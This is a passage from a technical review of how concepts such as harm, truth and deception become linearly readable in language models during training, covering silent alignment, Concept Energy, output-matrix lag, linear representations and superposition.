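so both weights grow roughly as e^(st/τ). Input directions that don't predict the target get no such push, and their weights stay near their random starting values. The first layer soon amplifies the relevant direction more than all the others. The output barely moves in the meantime, because it depends on the product of two numbers that are both small. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, named this effect silent alignment.

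Suppose a network has 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, s = 1, and σ sets the size of the starting weights. The relevant direction accounts for 90% of the first layer's squared weight after about 3.7τ, however small σ is. With σ = 0.001, the network has learned only 0.1% of the target by then, and it takes until about 7.3τ to learn half. With σ = 0.00001, it takes until 11.9τ to learn half. In general, alignment takes time of order τ/s, and the loss falls after a time of order (τ/s) ln(s/σ²).

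Atanasov and colleagues saw the same pattern in a non-linear network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The match between its neural tangent kernel and the labels levelled off at around t = 50, while the loss began to fall only at around t = 300. But they had first whitened the images, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. Without whitening, the first layer initially turns towards directions in which the data vary a lot. If a target depends equally on two inputs with variances of 9 and 1, the first layer starts out 39 degrees away from the target's direction and rotates towards it while the loss is falling. Language model activations vary far more along a few directions than along the rest, so they are closer to the unwhitened case.

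A language model also has many modes to learn. For all of them to align before the loss moves, the weakest has to align before the network learns the strongest:

1/s_min ≪ (1/s_max) ln(s_max/σ²)

If the strongest mode has s = 1 and the weakest is 100 times weaker, σ would have to be far below 10⁻²². In practice, the features for a rare concept would align while the loss was already falling for other reasons, so looking for a flat loss curve would not reveal the alignment. The effect is also weaker in networks with three or more layers, where shrinking σ delays alignment as much as it delays the fall in the loss, although alignment still came first in the experiments.

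### Hidden progress on parity

Progress can also be invisible when no single input correlates with the label. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parity, where the label is the product of k relevant inputs out of n. The loss stayed flat for a long time, then dropped suddenly. The network seems to have been making progress during the flat period rather than searching at random. None of a very large number of runs succeeded unusually early, and the time to success depended mostly on the starting weights, not on which examples the network saw.

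The gradient carries information about which inputs are relevant from the first step. Suppose a ReLU neuron's weights all start at 1, so that it is active when most inputs are 1. The gradient for weight i measures how strongly this majority vote correlates with the product of the label and xᵢ. If xᵢ is relevant, the label already contains it, and the two copies cancel because xᵢ² = 1, leaving a product of k − 1 inputs. If xᵢ is irrelevant, the product has k + 1 inputs. A majority vote correlates more strongly with short products than with long ones. For n = 101 and k = 2, the gradient's magnitude is about 0.04 for a relevant input and 0.0004 for an irrelevant one.

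An accurate enough average of the gradient therefore identifies the relevant inputs while the network's accuracy is still at chance. For k = 4, the two sizes are about 0.0004 and 0.00001, so the signal is 100 times weaker and takes roughly 10,000 times as many examples to detect. Barak and colleagues proved that ReLU networks can learn parities this way, but their proof covers only even k, starting weights of ±1 and very large batches. Their experiments also succeeded with small batches and other starting weights.

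To explain the sudden drop, they analysed a simpler network that multiplies k weighted sums. Each sum covers its own group of inputs, and each group contains one relevant input. If all weights start at 1, only those on the relevant inputs change, and their common value v follows

dv/dt = v^(k−1)

For k = 3, the solution is v = 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1. At t = 0.5, v has doubled, but with 100 inputs per group the error rate is still 49.8%, because the 99 irrelevant inputs together outweigh the relevant one. At t = 0.9, v is 10 and the error rate has fallen to 34%. In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose steadily while the loss was flat, and it behaved differently in networks trained on noise.

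Neither of these results shows that features change before a *probe* could detect the change. In an ordinary network, the output is a linear readout of the last hidden layer. A probe trained on that layer with enough labels can do at least as well as the output, even while the network's own output weights are still small. In the silent alignment example, the target is a linear function of the input, so a good probe could read it from the start, and alignment should only reduce the number of labels the probe needs.

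### Exact recovery during a plateau

Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, proved that features can develop during a plateau for a different kind of training step. The Muon optimiser splits the gradient of a weight matrix into A, Σ and Bᵀ, where Σ contains the strengths of the gradient's different directions. It then discards the strengths:

W ← W − η·ABᵀ

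Every direction in the gradient now moves the weights by the same amount, however weak it is, so the weights keep moving just as fast when the gradient becomes small.

The theorem concerns an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The target is a sum of r ReLU functions (r ≥ 2), each applied to a different input direction, and these directions are mutually perpendicular. The inputs are normally distributed, training uses exact updates on unlimited data without momentum, and the starting weights are large compared with a single step. The output weights stay fixed at a small value. The input must have at least 64r dimensions and at least r + 400 dimensions, so even a target with two directions requires 402.

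At the start, the AGOP of the network's output is equally large in all directions. Under these assumptions, its top r eigenvectors come to span exactly the r target directions while the loss is still within 1% of its starting value. The theorem guarantees that the loss later drops by 3% of the target's variance. As a rough example, let κ be the size of a starting weight divided by the size of a step. If κ = 1,000 is large enough for the theorem to apply, the eigenvectors span the target directions by step 101, and the guaranteed drop in the loss comes at about step 6,600 or later.

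The loss stays flat because the output weights are so small that no early change in the hidden layer could affect it much. "Exactly" refers to the order of the eigenvalues. Those of the target directions need to be larger than the others only by some fixed factor, which could be close to 1, and with limited data, noise could hide such a small difference.

Kumar also trained 33 finite networks, in which the loss alternated between two values for thousands of steps. In 29 of them, the target direction that the AGOP captured worst was still improving in the second half of training. In three networks with at least 16 target directions, it was never recovered. In a test closer to a probe, Kumar took the six cleanest cases, restricted the hidden weights to the AGOP's top directions and fitted new output weights. The networks' actual loss was 5 to 11 times higher than the loss after this refit.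 A new linear readout could therefore use features that the networks' own outputs did not, so a probe might well have detected them during the plateau.

It's unclear how much of this applies to language models. In deeper networks, momentum and the approximate update that Muon uses in practice both disrupted the effect, and Kumar reports only limited results for transformers.

### Concept Energy

Wang and colleagues tested directly whether a gradient signal comes before readability in a language model. At each checkpoint they trained a linear probe for a concept and collected the k directions it uses in a matrix U. They then computed g, the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activation, and measured the share of its squared length that lies along the probe's directions:

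π = Σ|Uᵀg|² / Σ|g|² = tr(UᵀGU) / tr(G)

Here G is the average of ggᵀ, and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. In an activation with d entries, k random directions would capture a share of k/d on average. Wang and colleagues therefore define

engagement = log₂(π / (k/d))

Concept Energy = engagement of the real probe − engagement of a control probe

The control probe learns random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, so subtracting its engagement removes whatever comes from recognising individual words. In Pythia-410M, the median Concept Energy for parts of speech was 0.38 from step 64 onwards, so the real probe's directions captured about 1.3 times (2^0.38) as much of the gradient as the control's.

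G is an AGOP of the loss, whereas the neural feature ansatz uses the gradient of the output. The gradient of the loss is the gradient of the output weighted by the model's prediction errors. Concept Energy can therefore fall because the model's predictions have improved, even if its output depends on the concept as much as before.

The study covered 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, from step 1 to step 143,000, with the step count roughly doubling each time. All 12 concepts were linguistic. Five were statistics of how often words and short sequences occur, four were syntactic (such as part of speech), and three were semantic (such as whether a name refers to a person or a place). For each concept, Wang and colleagues compared the training step of the first clear peak in Concept Energy with that of the probe's steepest gain, and counted the two as simultaneous if they were less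 than half a checkpoint interval apart. The peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and for 9 in Pythia-1B.

The result depends heavily on the choice of the first peak, as the study's own comparison shows:

| Date assigned to Concept Energy | Pythia-410M: earlier / same / later | Pythia-1B: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest point | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
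| Half of the total energy reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The total in the last row is the area under the positive part of the curve, with training steps on a logarithmic scale. About 45% of the layer curves had more than one peak, and taking the earliest favours an early date. It is also doubtful that two of the concepts, the length and depth of grammatical dependencies, were readable, because the real probe scored below the control probe at every checkpoint. Without these two, the first peak came earlier for 9 of 10 concepts in the smaller model and 8 of 10 in the larger one.

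### What a single mode predicts

The linear network gives a prediction to compare with these dates. Write a = pq again for the strength learned so far, with p = q = √a. The prediction error is proportional to s − a, so the gradient of the loss at the hidden layer is proportional to √a·(s − a), and its average square is

a(s − a)²

For a single mode, the gradient signal peaks at a = s/3. The hidden signal √a, which determines the gap a probe can use, grows at a rate of √a·(s − a)/τ. This rate is the square root of the expression for the gradient signal, so it peaks at the same moment. If growth is measured on a logarithmic time scale, as Wang and colleagues do, the probe's signal grows fastest slightly later. With s = 1 and a starting strength of 0.001, the difference is 7%, which they would count as simultaneous.

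Text is partly unpredictable, which can be modelled by adding noise with standard deviation ν to the target. The average square then becomes a[(s − a)² + ν²]. This noise makes the peak come later, and if ν is above 0.58s there is no peak, because the energy rises for as long as the network is learning. This may be why Concept Energy for word frequency stayed high late in training.

So the simplest theory predicts that the gradient signal arrives together with the probe's gain or after it. Parts of speech fit this prediction in both models, but for some other concepts the signal arrives long before the gain. These long leads could occur because a concept consists of several modes, because the first of several peaks was chosen, or because the rest of the gradient changed, since Concept Energy measures a share of the total. The calculation covers one mode of a linear network, so it cannot establish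 anything certain about Pythia.

Another worry is that the same probe supplies both dates. To check this, Wang and colleagues split the training sentences for parts of speech in half and trained a separate probe on each half. They took the energy date from one half and the readability date from the other, and the two dates coincided whichever half they used for each. The energy dates from the two halves also agreed in 23 of Pythia-410M's 24 layers, which shows that the energy date is reproducible. But the energy and readability dates for parts of speech in that model had also coincided in the main analysis, so the check can't show whether the lead for the other 11 concepts would remain with separate probes.

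### When outputs lag behind activations

There is stronger evidence that probes detect information before a model's *outputs* show it. In Pythia-410M, Wang and colleagues' probe for whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest at around step 297, and Concept Energy first peaked at around step 357. The model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest at around step 1,414. The gradient therefore gave no earlier sign of the change in behaviour than the probe did.

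He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, trace part of such delays to the last step of the computation. A language model scores each possible next token v by multiplying its final activation h by a row w_v of an output matrix. Training changes both, so the score changes by

Δh·w_v + h·Δw_v + Δh·Δw_v

A model might therefore start to give the right answer because its activations improved, because its output matrix improved, or both. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher probability than "are". Multiplying the same activation by the output matrix from the end of training makes "are" more likely than "is".

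In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural by step 512, when the model's choice between the two verb forms was still at chance. Probes that saw only the words of the prompt also stayed near chance. This kind of gap is possible because the model can choose between the verb forms using only the difference between their rows in the unembedding matrix. If singular and plural subjects differ along a direction at right angles to that difference, a probe can separate them even though the distinction doesn't affect the model's choice.

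A slow output matrix is not the whole explanation. The activations themselves probably had to change before the output could express the subject's number. When He and colleagues tried the output matrices from the other intermediate checkpoints on the activations from step 512, even the best was at chance. The final matrix did raise the smaller model's accuracy at step 1,000 from 0.800 to 0.925, but accuracy fell to 0.566 when they rotated that matrix to match the orientation of the model's own matrix at that step.

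For next-token prediction in general, the output matrix does lag behind the activations. Using the matrix from step 1,000 on Pythia-1B's activations from step 256 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats. The matrix changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, about 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training. In a further experiment, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in this matrix's learning rate. The typical feature in the matrix peaked at step 64 by default, at step 32 when the rate was quadrupled, and at step 128 when it was cut to a quarter. The gap between probe and output also closed sooner when the matrix learned faster, but the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. The small-model results come from one run per setting, in models with only 31 million parameters.

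Dating a safety concept by a model's answers may therefore give too late a date, especially in the first 1% or so of training. The delay probably matters more for harm than for deception, because harm should become readable early. If deception becomes readable late, the output matrix will have settled long before then.

### How much of an activation the output needs

Much of an activation also has little effect on the model's output. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, split activations into components and gave each a weight between 0 and 1. They chose the weights to preserve a particular target while keeping the sum of the weights small, then ran the model on the weighted activations. The table gives medians over seven models, each with eight checkpoints.

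| What the weights had to preserve | Total weight kept | Error in the activation | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.37 |
| The predictions of a simple readout | 83.4% | 0.270 | 0.47 |
| The model's own output | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.80 |

An error of 1 is what one would get by replacing every activation with the average one. The output therefore survived almost intact even when the activations had lost nearly all of their variation. For a small change Δ to the activation, the output's distribution changes by about

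½ E[ΔᵀGΔ]

where G is a sensitivity matrix similar to the one in Concept Energy, except that the next tokens come from the model's own predictions instead of real text. A large Δ does little harm if it lies along directions in which G is small.

Bernas and colleagues do not date the onset of any concept, despite their paper's title. They set no threshold for sufficiency, and they don't follow individual components from one checkpoint to the next. The weighted activations disturbed the output more at later checkpoints in the Pythia models, but less in EuroBERT-210M. The components are also unlabeled, so the study doesn't show whether a concept such as harm falls inside the small part needed for the output.

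### Could the gradient give a warning?

Concept Energy in its present form would be a poor way to warn a developer that deception is about to become readable, mainly because it needs a probe to supply the concept's directions. Those directions mean little while the probe is at chance, and once it does better than chance, the developer can watch the probe instead.

A peak can also be identified only after it has passed. When the number of steps doubles between checkpoints, a peak at step 256 can't be confirmed before step 512. In Pythia-410M, the first peak led the probe's steepest gain by less than a factor of two for 4 of the 12 concepts, including named entities (1.8), so it would have been confirmed only after that gain. The rule that decides which peaks count also rescales each curve by its range over the whole run, which isn't known until the run ends.

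Even a confirmed peak would not indicate how long to wait, because the lead ranged from almost nothing for parts of speech to a factor of about 59 for categories of verbs. A peak may also be a false alarm. One word statistic measures how much the word two places back adds to the prediction of the current word. In Pythia-410M, its energy peaked at step 128 in most of the shallow layers, but the best probe still explained only 16% of its variation at the end of training.

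The gradient of the loss could also miss a concept that is readable but has little effect on the next token, as may be the case with truth. It could miss rare concepts too, because averaging the gradient over ordinary text would dilute their signal, as it does with any AGOP.

A fairer test would fix the alarm rule in advance and let it use only the checkpoints available so far. It would include concepts that never become readable, to measure false alarms, and compare the gradient with simpler signals, such as the slope of the probe's own curve or the number of labels the probe needs. Silent alignment gives some reason to expect that number to fall early. As a related next step, He and colleagues propose testing whether combining probes, outputs and output matrices from other checkpoints would improve forecasts of capabilities, including safety-relevant ones.

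## Why would predicting the next word make a concept linear?

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from scores that are linear in its final activation. A concept that the next word directly expresses, such as gender or the language of a text, therefore tends to become a direction in that activation. Truth is harder to explain, because the next word rarely reveals whether the previous statement was true. In 2025, researchers built a small transformer that learns a linear truth direction. It memorises facts first and develops this direction later.

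### From odds to directions

Let h be the model's final activation and w_v the row of the output matrix for token v. The probability of v is proportional to exp(h·w_v), so the log-odds between two tokens are

ln [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(w_queen − w_king)

The right-hand side is a linear probe on h whose weights are the difference between two rows. This is true for any model weights, including random ones. Training matters because it can make many word pairs share one direction.

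Suppose a context leaves open whether the next word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman, and that the two are independent. The odds of "queen" against "king" then equal the odds of "reine" against "roi", so a model with the right probabilities must satisfy

h·(w_queen − w_king) = h·(w_reine − w_roi)

for every such context. If the activations from these contexts span the whole space, the two differences have to be equal, and one gender direction serves both languages. More generally, the probabilities of independent concepts multiply, and a softmax turns sums of scores into products of probabilities. A model can therefore represent ten independent yes-or-no concepts by adding up ten vectors, instead of storing a separate vector for each of the 1,024 combinations.

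*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem. In its model of text, a context determines some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not whether it is "king" or "queen". Each combination of concept values has its own token, so the next token reveals the value of every concept. If a model has learned the right odds for a concept, and these odds don't depend on the other concepts, then all pairs of words that differ only in that concept have parallel difference vectors. Strictly, this applies only to the part of each difference vector that affects the odds in contexts that leave the concept open. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) proposes a similar model without the restriction to yes-or-no concepts.

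The theorem doesn't cover contexts that determine the concept. After "She is the country's", the probability of "king" should be almost zero, so the log-odds keep growing as long as training continues. Jiang and colleagues studied this case separately, using one fixed activation for "concept present", another for "concept absent", and an exponential loss. They proved that under gradient descent, the differences for all word pairs end up pointing in the same direction.

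In the simplest case, the two activations are h and −h, with h of length 1. Let Δ be the difference for one word pair. Training changes only the part of Δ along h. If that part starts at zero, it grows as ln(1 + 2t), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Suppose two word pairs have differences that start with length 1, at right angles to h and to each other. Their cosine similarity is 0.55 at t = 1, 0.90 at t = 10 and 0.97 at t = 100. The directions align quickly at first and then more and more slowly, without a sudden jump.

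In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues found average cosine similarities of 0.97 or higher. In LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish sentences aligned better with the difference between French and Spanish words than with unrelated word pairs. This alignment was weaker than in the simulations.

Perfect alignment is the limit for an idealised part of the training task. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the whole course of learning for a linear network with two yes-or-no concepts, such as shape and colour. They measured the cosine similarity α between the shape direction for red objects and the shape direction for blue ones, and found that it ends at

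α = (1 − √(ν_x·ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x·ν_y))

Here ν_x measures how strongly the inputs vary with the XOR of shape and colour, relative to shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the targets. If both are 0.25, α ends at 0.6. A probe that separates red squares from red circles with a gap of s = 3 (AUROC 0.98) then separates blue squares from blue circles with a gap of about 1.8 (AUROC 0.90). So a concept can be readable in every context even if its direction differs somewhat between them.

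### Three meanings of "linear"

Researchers may call a concept linear because word pairs such as king/queen and man/woman differ along a common direction, because a linear probe can measure the concept, or because adding a vector to the activation h changes the concept in the output. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) connect these three meanings in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They define a concept as linearly represented in the output matrix if the difference for every word pair is a positive multiple of one vector. They prove that the same vector then works as a probe for which word of a pair comes next. They also define a matching vector for contexts, and prove that adding it to h changes the odds of the target concept but not those of concepts that can vary independently of it. Both definitions assume that the next word reveals the concept's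 value.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, most of them grammatical. Word pairs illustrating the same concept shared a direction for all but one, the relation between a thing and its part. The French–Spanish direction, which they computed from word pairs alone, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text.

The training loss doesn't determine the angles between directions. Multiplying every row of the output matrix by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the inverse of Aᵀ leaves all scores the same. This changes the angles but not the best AUROC a linear probe can reach. Park and colleagues therefore choose a way of measuring angles that puts independent concepts nearly at right angles. The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. *The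 Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that links linearity more closely to the model's predictions. Under certain conditions, if several models give the same output probabilities, either all of them have a given linear property or none do.

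Park and colleagues' results are about the final activation, not the middle layers where researchers usually place probes. The results also depend on pairs of next words that differ in the concept, and truth has no obvious pairs of this kind. For example, a full stop can follow both "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome".

### Word embeddings learn topics first

For Word2Vec, the early word-vector method, theorists can calculate from word counts which directions appear first. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced its loss with a simpler approximation and solved the training. Let P_ij be how often words i and j occur near each other, and PᵢPⱼ how often they would do so by chance. Training pushes the inner product of the two word vectors towards

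M_ij = (P_ij − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(P_ij + PᵢPⱼ)

This is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that do so three times as often, and −2 for words that never do.

The word vectors learn the eigenvectors of M one at a time, in order of eigenvalue, largest first. An eigenvector with eigenvalue λ appears after a time of about (1/λ)·ln(λ/s₀²), where s₀ is its initial size, much like a mode in Saxe and colleagues' linear network. Saxe and colleagues' formula required uncorrelated inputs, whereas M can come from any text. However, Karkada and colleagues assume a particular weighting of word pairs, small starting weights and infinitely small training steps on the whole corpus, and their derivation isn't fully rigorous for random starting weights. After training on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified model answered 65.1% of analogy questions correctly, compared with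 68.0% for Word2Vec.

The strongest eigenvectors corresponded to the broad topics of biography, government and geography. More abstract concepts, such as verb tense, had no eigenvector of their own. The part shared by differences like went − going lay mostly in a handful of strong eigenvectors, many of them related to history or change over time, while many weaker eigenvectors contributed noise. As training adds weaker eigenvectors, the signal-to-noise ratio for such a concept first rises and then falls. A probe trained on few labels might therefore read an abstract concept best partway through training.

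Harm resembles a topic, since words for weapons, injuries and crimes often occur together. By this theory, harm should have a large eigenvalue, and the model should learn it early. Truth can't appear in word vectors, because "Paris" has the same vector in true and false sentences.

The order in which a model learns directions also depends on the loss. In *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a simplified next-token model learned its directions one after another under an ordinary squared loss, but all at once under a reweighted one.

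### How often a fact has to appear

Frequency also matters in full-size language models. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they built a linear map from the activation for the subject ("France") to the activation from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). They tested the map by using it to edit a subject's activation and counting how often the model then gave a different subject's answer. This success rate correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object occurred together in the training text (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59).

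The average success rate passed 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the two OLMo models, the threshold was the same early and late in training, so it can be used to predict when a relation will reach it. If the typical pair in a relation occurs 10,000 times, spread evenly over OLMo-7B's 2 trillion training tokens, it reaches 1,000 occurrences after 200 billion tokens. If the typical pair occurs only 500 times in all of the training data, the relation never reaches the threshold.

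These are correlations, because Merullo and colleagues did not change how often any fact appeared. A model can also recall facts without a good linear map for them. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits through the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had occurred together about 21 times on average. A linear map from France to Paris also doesn't give the model a direction for truth, which would require comparing the stored fact with the claim in the text.

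### A reason to track truth

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model that has learned facts also tracks whether a text gets them right because false statements tend to occur near other false statements. A text that claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely to go on to claim that the earth is flat, so a model can predict the second claim better if it has detected that the first is false.

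To find out whether such clustering is enough to produce a truth direction, they generated sequences of four tokens:

x y x′ y′

Here x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are their attributes, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. True and false sequences do not differ in style or vocabulary, so the only way to detect a false one is to compare y with the correct attribute of x.

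Suppose that the number of possible attributes, A, is large. A model that ignores truth faces two kinds of uncertainty when it predicts y′. It doesn't know whether the sequence is true, which costs H₂(ρ) bits on average, and if the sequence is false, it doesn't know which random attribute comes next, which costs (1 − ρ)·log₂A. A model that tracks truth pays only the second cost, so it gains

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

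This is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, 0.01 bits at ρ = 0.999, and 0 bits at ρ = 1.

### How a match shrinks the activation

Ravfogel and colleagues first analysed a transformer with a single attention layer that averages over all tokens so far. The activation has two entries for each token, one for the token as an input and one for it as a possible output. For a subject, the trained layer adds the correct attribute to the output entries and subtracts the subject from the input entries, and it does the reverse for an attribute. The table shows the result if the two tokens' effects are equally strong.

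| Token or pair | France (input) | Japan (input) | Paris (output) | Tokyo (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −α | 0 | +β | 0 |
| Paris | +α | 0 | −β | 0 |
| Tokyo | 0 | +α | 0 | −β |
| France + Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| France + Tokyo | −α | +α | +β | −β |

The stored fact and the stated fact cancel in a true pair, but in a false pair all four contributions remain and make the activation vector longer.

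This difference in length is not yet linearly readable. The layer adds one contribution for the subject and one for the attribute, so any linear score has the form a(x) + b(y). The true pairs France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo have the same total score as the false pairs France–Tokyo and Japan–Paris, because both totals contain the same four terms. As in the earlier XOR problem, no cut-off can put both true pairs on one side and both false pairs on the other.

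The network then normalises the activation by dividing it by its length. At the second token, the activation also contains two entries of 1, one for the token itself and one for its position. Averaging over two tokens halves the contributions, so with α = β = 2, a false pair has four extra entries of size 1. The length is √2 ≈ 1.41 for a true pair and √6 ≈ 2.45 for a false one. After normalisation, the position entry is 1/1.41 = 0.71 for a true pair and 1/2.45 = 0.41 for a false one. A probe that reads only this entry, with a cut-off of 0.55, can classify every pair correctly.

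Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, with this structure, a linear separator exists at the second token with normalisation but not without it. The shorter length also affects how the model predicts y′. After normalisation, the scores are larger after a true pair than after a false one, which makes the model more confident in the correct attribute. The probabilities are flatter after a false pair.

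### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues also proved that gradient descent can build this structure in three large steps in a simplified version of the model. The first step stores the correct attribute for each subject. The second makes each subject subtract its own representation, which shortens the activation and so raises the normalised score of the right answer. The third makes each attribute cancel what its subject added. When the model predicts y′, the leftovers from the first fact lengthen the activation, and the cancellation removes them. The cancellation fails when y doesn't match x, so the model acquires a truth detector as a by-product. The model has to store the facts first, because until then there is nothing to cancel.

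They then trained a one-layer model with learnable embeddings and attention on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with ρ = 0.99. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct attribute with a probability near 1 even after a false pair. Truth became linearly readable abruptly at around batch 7,500, after about a million sequences. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after false pairs. Probes on the activations before normalisation stayed at chance accuracy.

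At ρ = 0.99, only about 10,000 in a million sequences are false, which probably explains part of the delay. Truth became readable even later when false sequences were rarer, but it still became readable at ρ = 0.999. H₂(ρ) measures the size of the incentive, not the training time, and Ravfogel and colleagues leave a theory of the delay to future work.

At ρ = 1, every training sequence is true, so tracking truth doesn't improve prediction. The simple model with fixed attention still learns a truth direction because it has to remove the clutter from the first fact, and that direction also works on false sequences, which were absent from training. The full model doesn't learn one because it can adjust its attention and learns to attend only to x′, which removes the clutter without comparing x and y. Ravfogel and colleagues calculated that the gradient pushes attention this way on true sequences,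 but their calculation doesn't explain why a truth direction still forms when ρ is slightly below 1.

How readable truth is also depends on the token at which a probe reads the activation. In the full one-layer model, truth was much more readable at x′ than at y. In four of five runs with three layers, the model first compared the pair at y and then copied the result to x′.

### Does real text reward tracking truth?

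Ravfogel and colleagues found evidence that falsehoods cluster in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had judged whether each event was factual. Of the 71,274 events labeled as certainly true or certainly false, 2.1% were false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance.

This is weak support for the hypothesis. The labels record whether an event happened according to the text, so a correct report that an attack did *not* take place counts as false. The incentive is also small. If one event is false, the chance that another in the same article is false rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%, which saves roughly 0.0003 bits per event on average, almost 300 times less than in the artificial data at ρ = 0.99. However, a model could combine evidence from many statements, and falsehoods may cluster more strongly in other kinds of text,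 such as conspiracy forums.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers with two to nine layers on ordinary sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts. The models again memorised the facts first and separated true from false later. This shows that the process works with natural sentences, but the researchers built the clustering into the data by pairing true statements with true ones and false with false. They trained on one relation at a time, so they didn't test whether a truth direction for workplaces, say, would also work for birthplaces.

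Finally, they tested Llama-3-8B, a fully trained language model, on statements about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely when two false statements preceded the question than when two true ones did. Adding the difference between the average true and average false activations at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely again. The hypothesis predicts this, but a model that simply continues the pattern in its prompt would also give more wrong answers after false statements. In checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, truth became readable gradually, and they found no evidence that normalisation was responsible.

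### Ingredients and incentive

These results suggest that, roughly, a concept should become linearly readable once tracking it lowers the loss and the model has already learned what it needs to compute the concept. This condition is generalised from small models and has not been proved. The simple model at ρ = 1 is an exception, since it learned a truth direction that did not lower its loss. The condition also does not guarantee that the representation will be linear, which depended on normalisation in Ravfogel and colleagues' model.

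The condition could explain why truth becomes readable gradually in a large model even if the change is abrupt for each fact. Suppose that a model has stored a fraction q of the facts in a test set. A probe gives true statements about stored facts a high score, false ones a low score, and all statements about unknown facts the same score in between. A true and a false statement then tie only if both concern unknown facts, so

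AUROC = 1 − ½(1 − q)²

This is 0.60 when the model knows a tenth of the facts, 0.72 when it knows a quarter, and 0.88 when it knows half. If this is right, a probe at an early checkpoint should do well on common facts and stay near chance on rare ones. Researchers could check this by sorting the test statements by how often each fact appears in the training text.

The condition again suggests that harm becomes readable before deception. Deception has more components (belief, statement and intent), and the incentive to learn it may also be weaker. Combining these components improves next-word prediction only if the later text depends on the deception, as when a character in a novel gets caught.

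The incentive to track truth is the easier part to test. One could train two models on the same true and false statements, grouped by truth for one model and shuffled for the other. Each statement would appear equally often in both training sets, but tracking truth would improve next-word prediction only in the grouped one. If truth became linearly readable equally early in both models, clustering would not explain it.

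## When is a concept learned without becoming a single direction?

A language model can learn a concept that has no direction of its own. The concept may share a direction with others, spread over several dimensions, or exist only as a relation between two other features. Sharing a direction usually interferes little with a linear probe, and a concept that needs several dimensions is often still readable. But sometimes no linear probe can detect a relation, even when the model represents everything needed to compute it. This matters most for deception, which is partly a relation between what a speaker believes and what they assert.

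### More features than dimensions

The activations of Qwen2.5-7B have room for at most 3,584 directions at right angles to one another. Text probably contains many more features than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. Their toy network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover x:

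h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature xᵢ is usually zero and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. Column wᵢ of W is the direction for feature i. Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the squared error on feature i.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. Representing a feature lowers the first sum, but overlap between directions raises the second. This overlap causes interference, in which one active feature changes the reading of another. A linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions, so it keeps the most important ones and drops the rest.

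The ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference. If two features point in opposite directions, activating one makes the other's reading negative, and the ReLU sets that reading to zero. Elhage and colleagues trained the network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

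### Two features in one dimension

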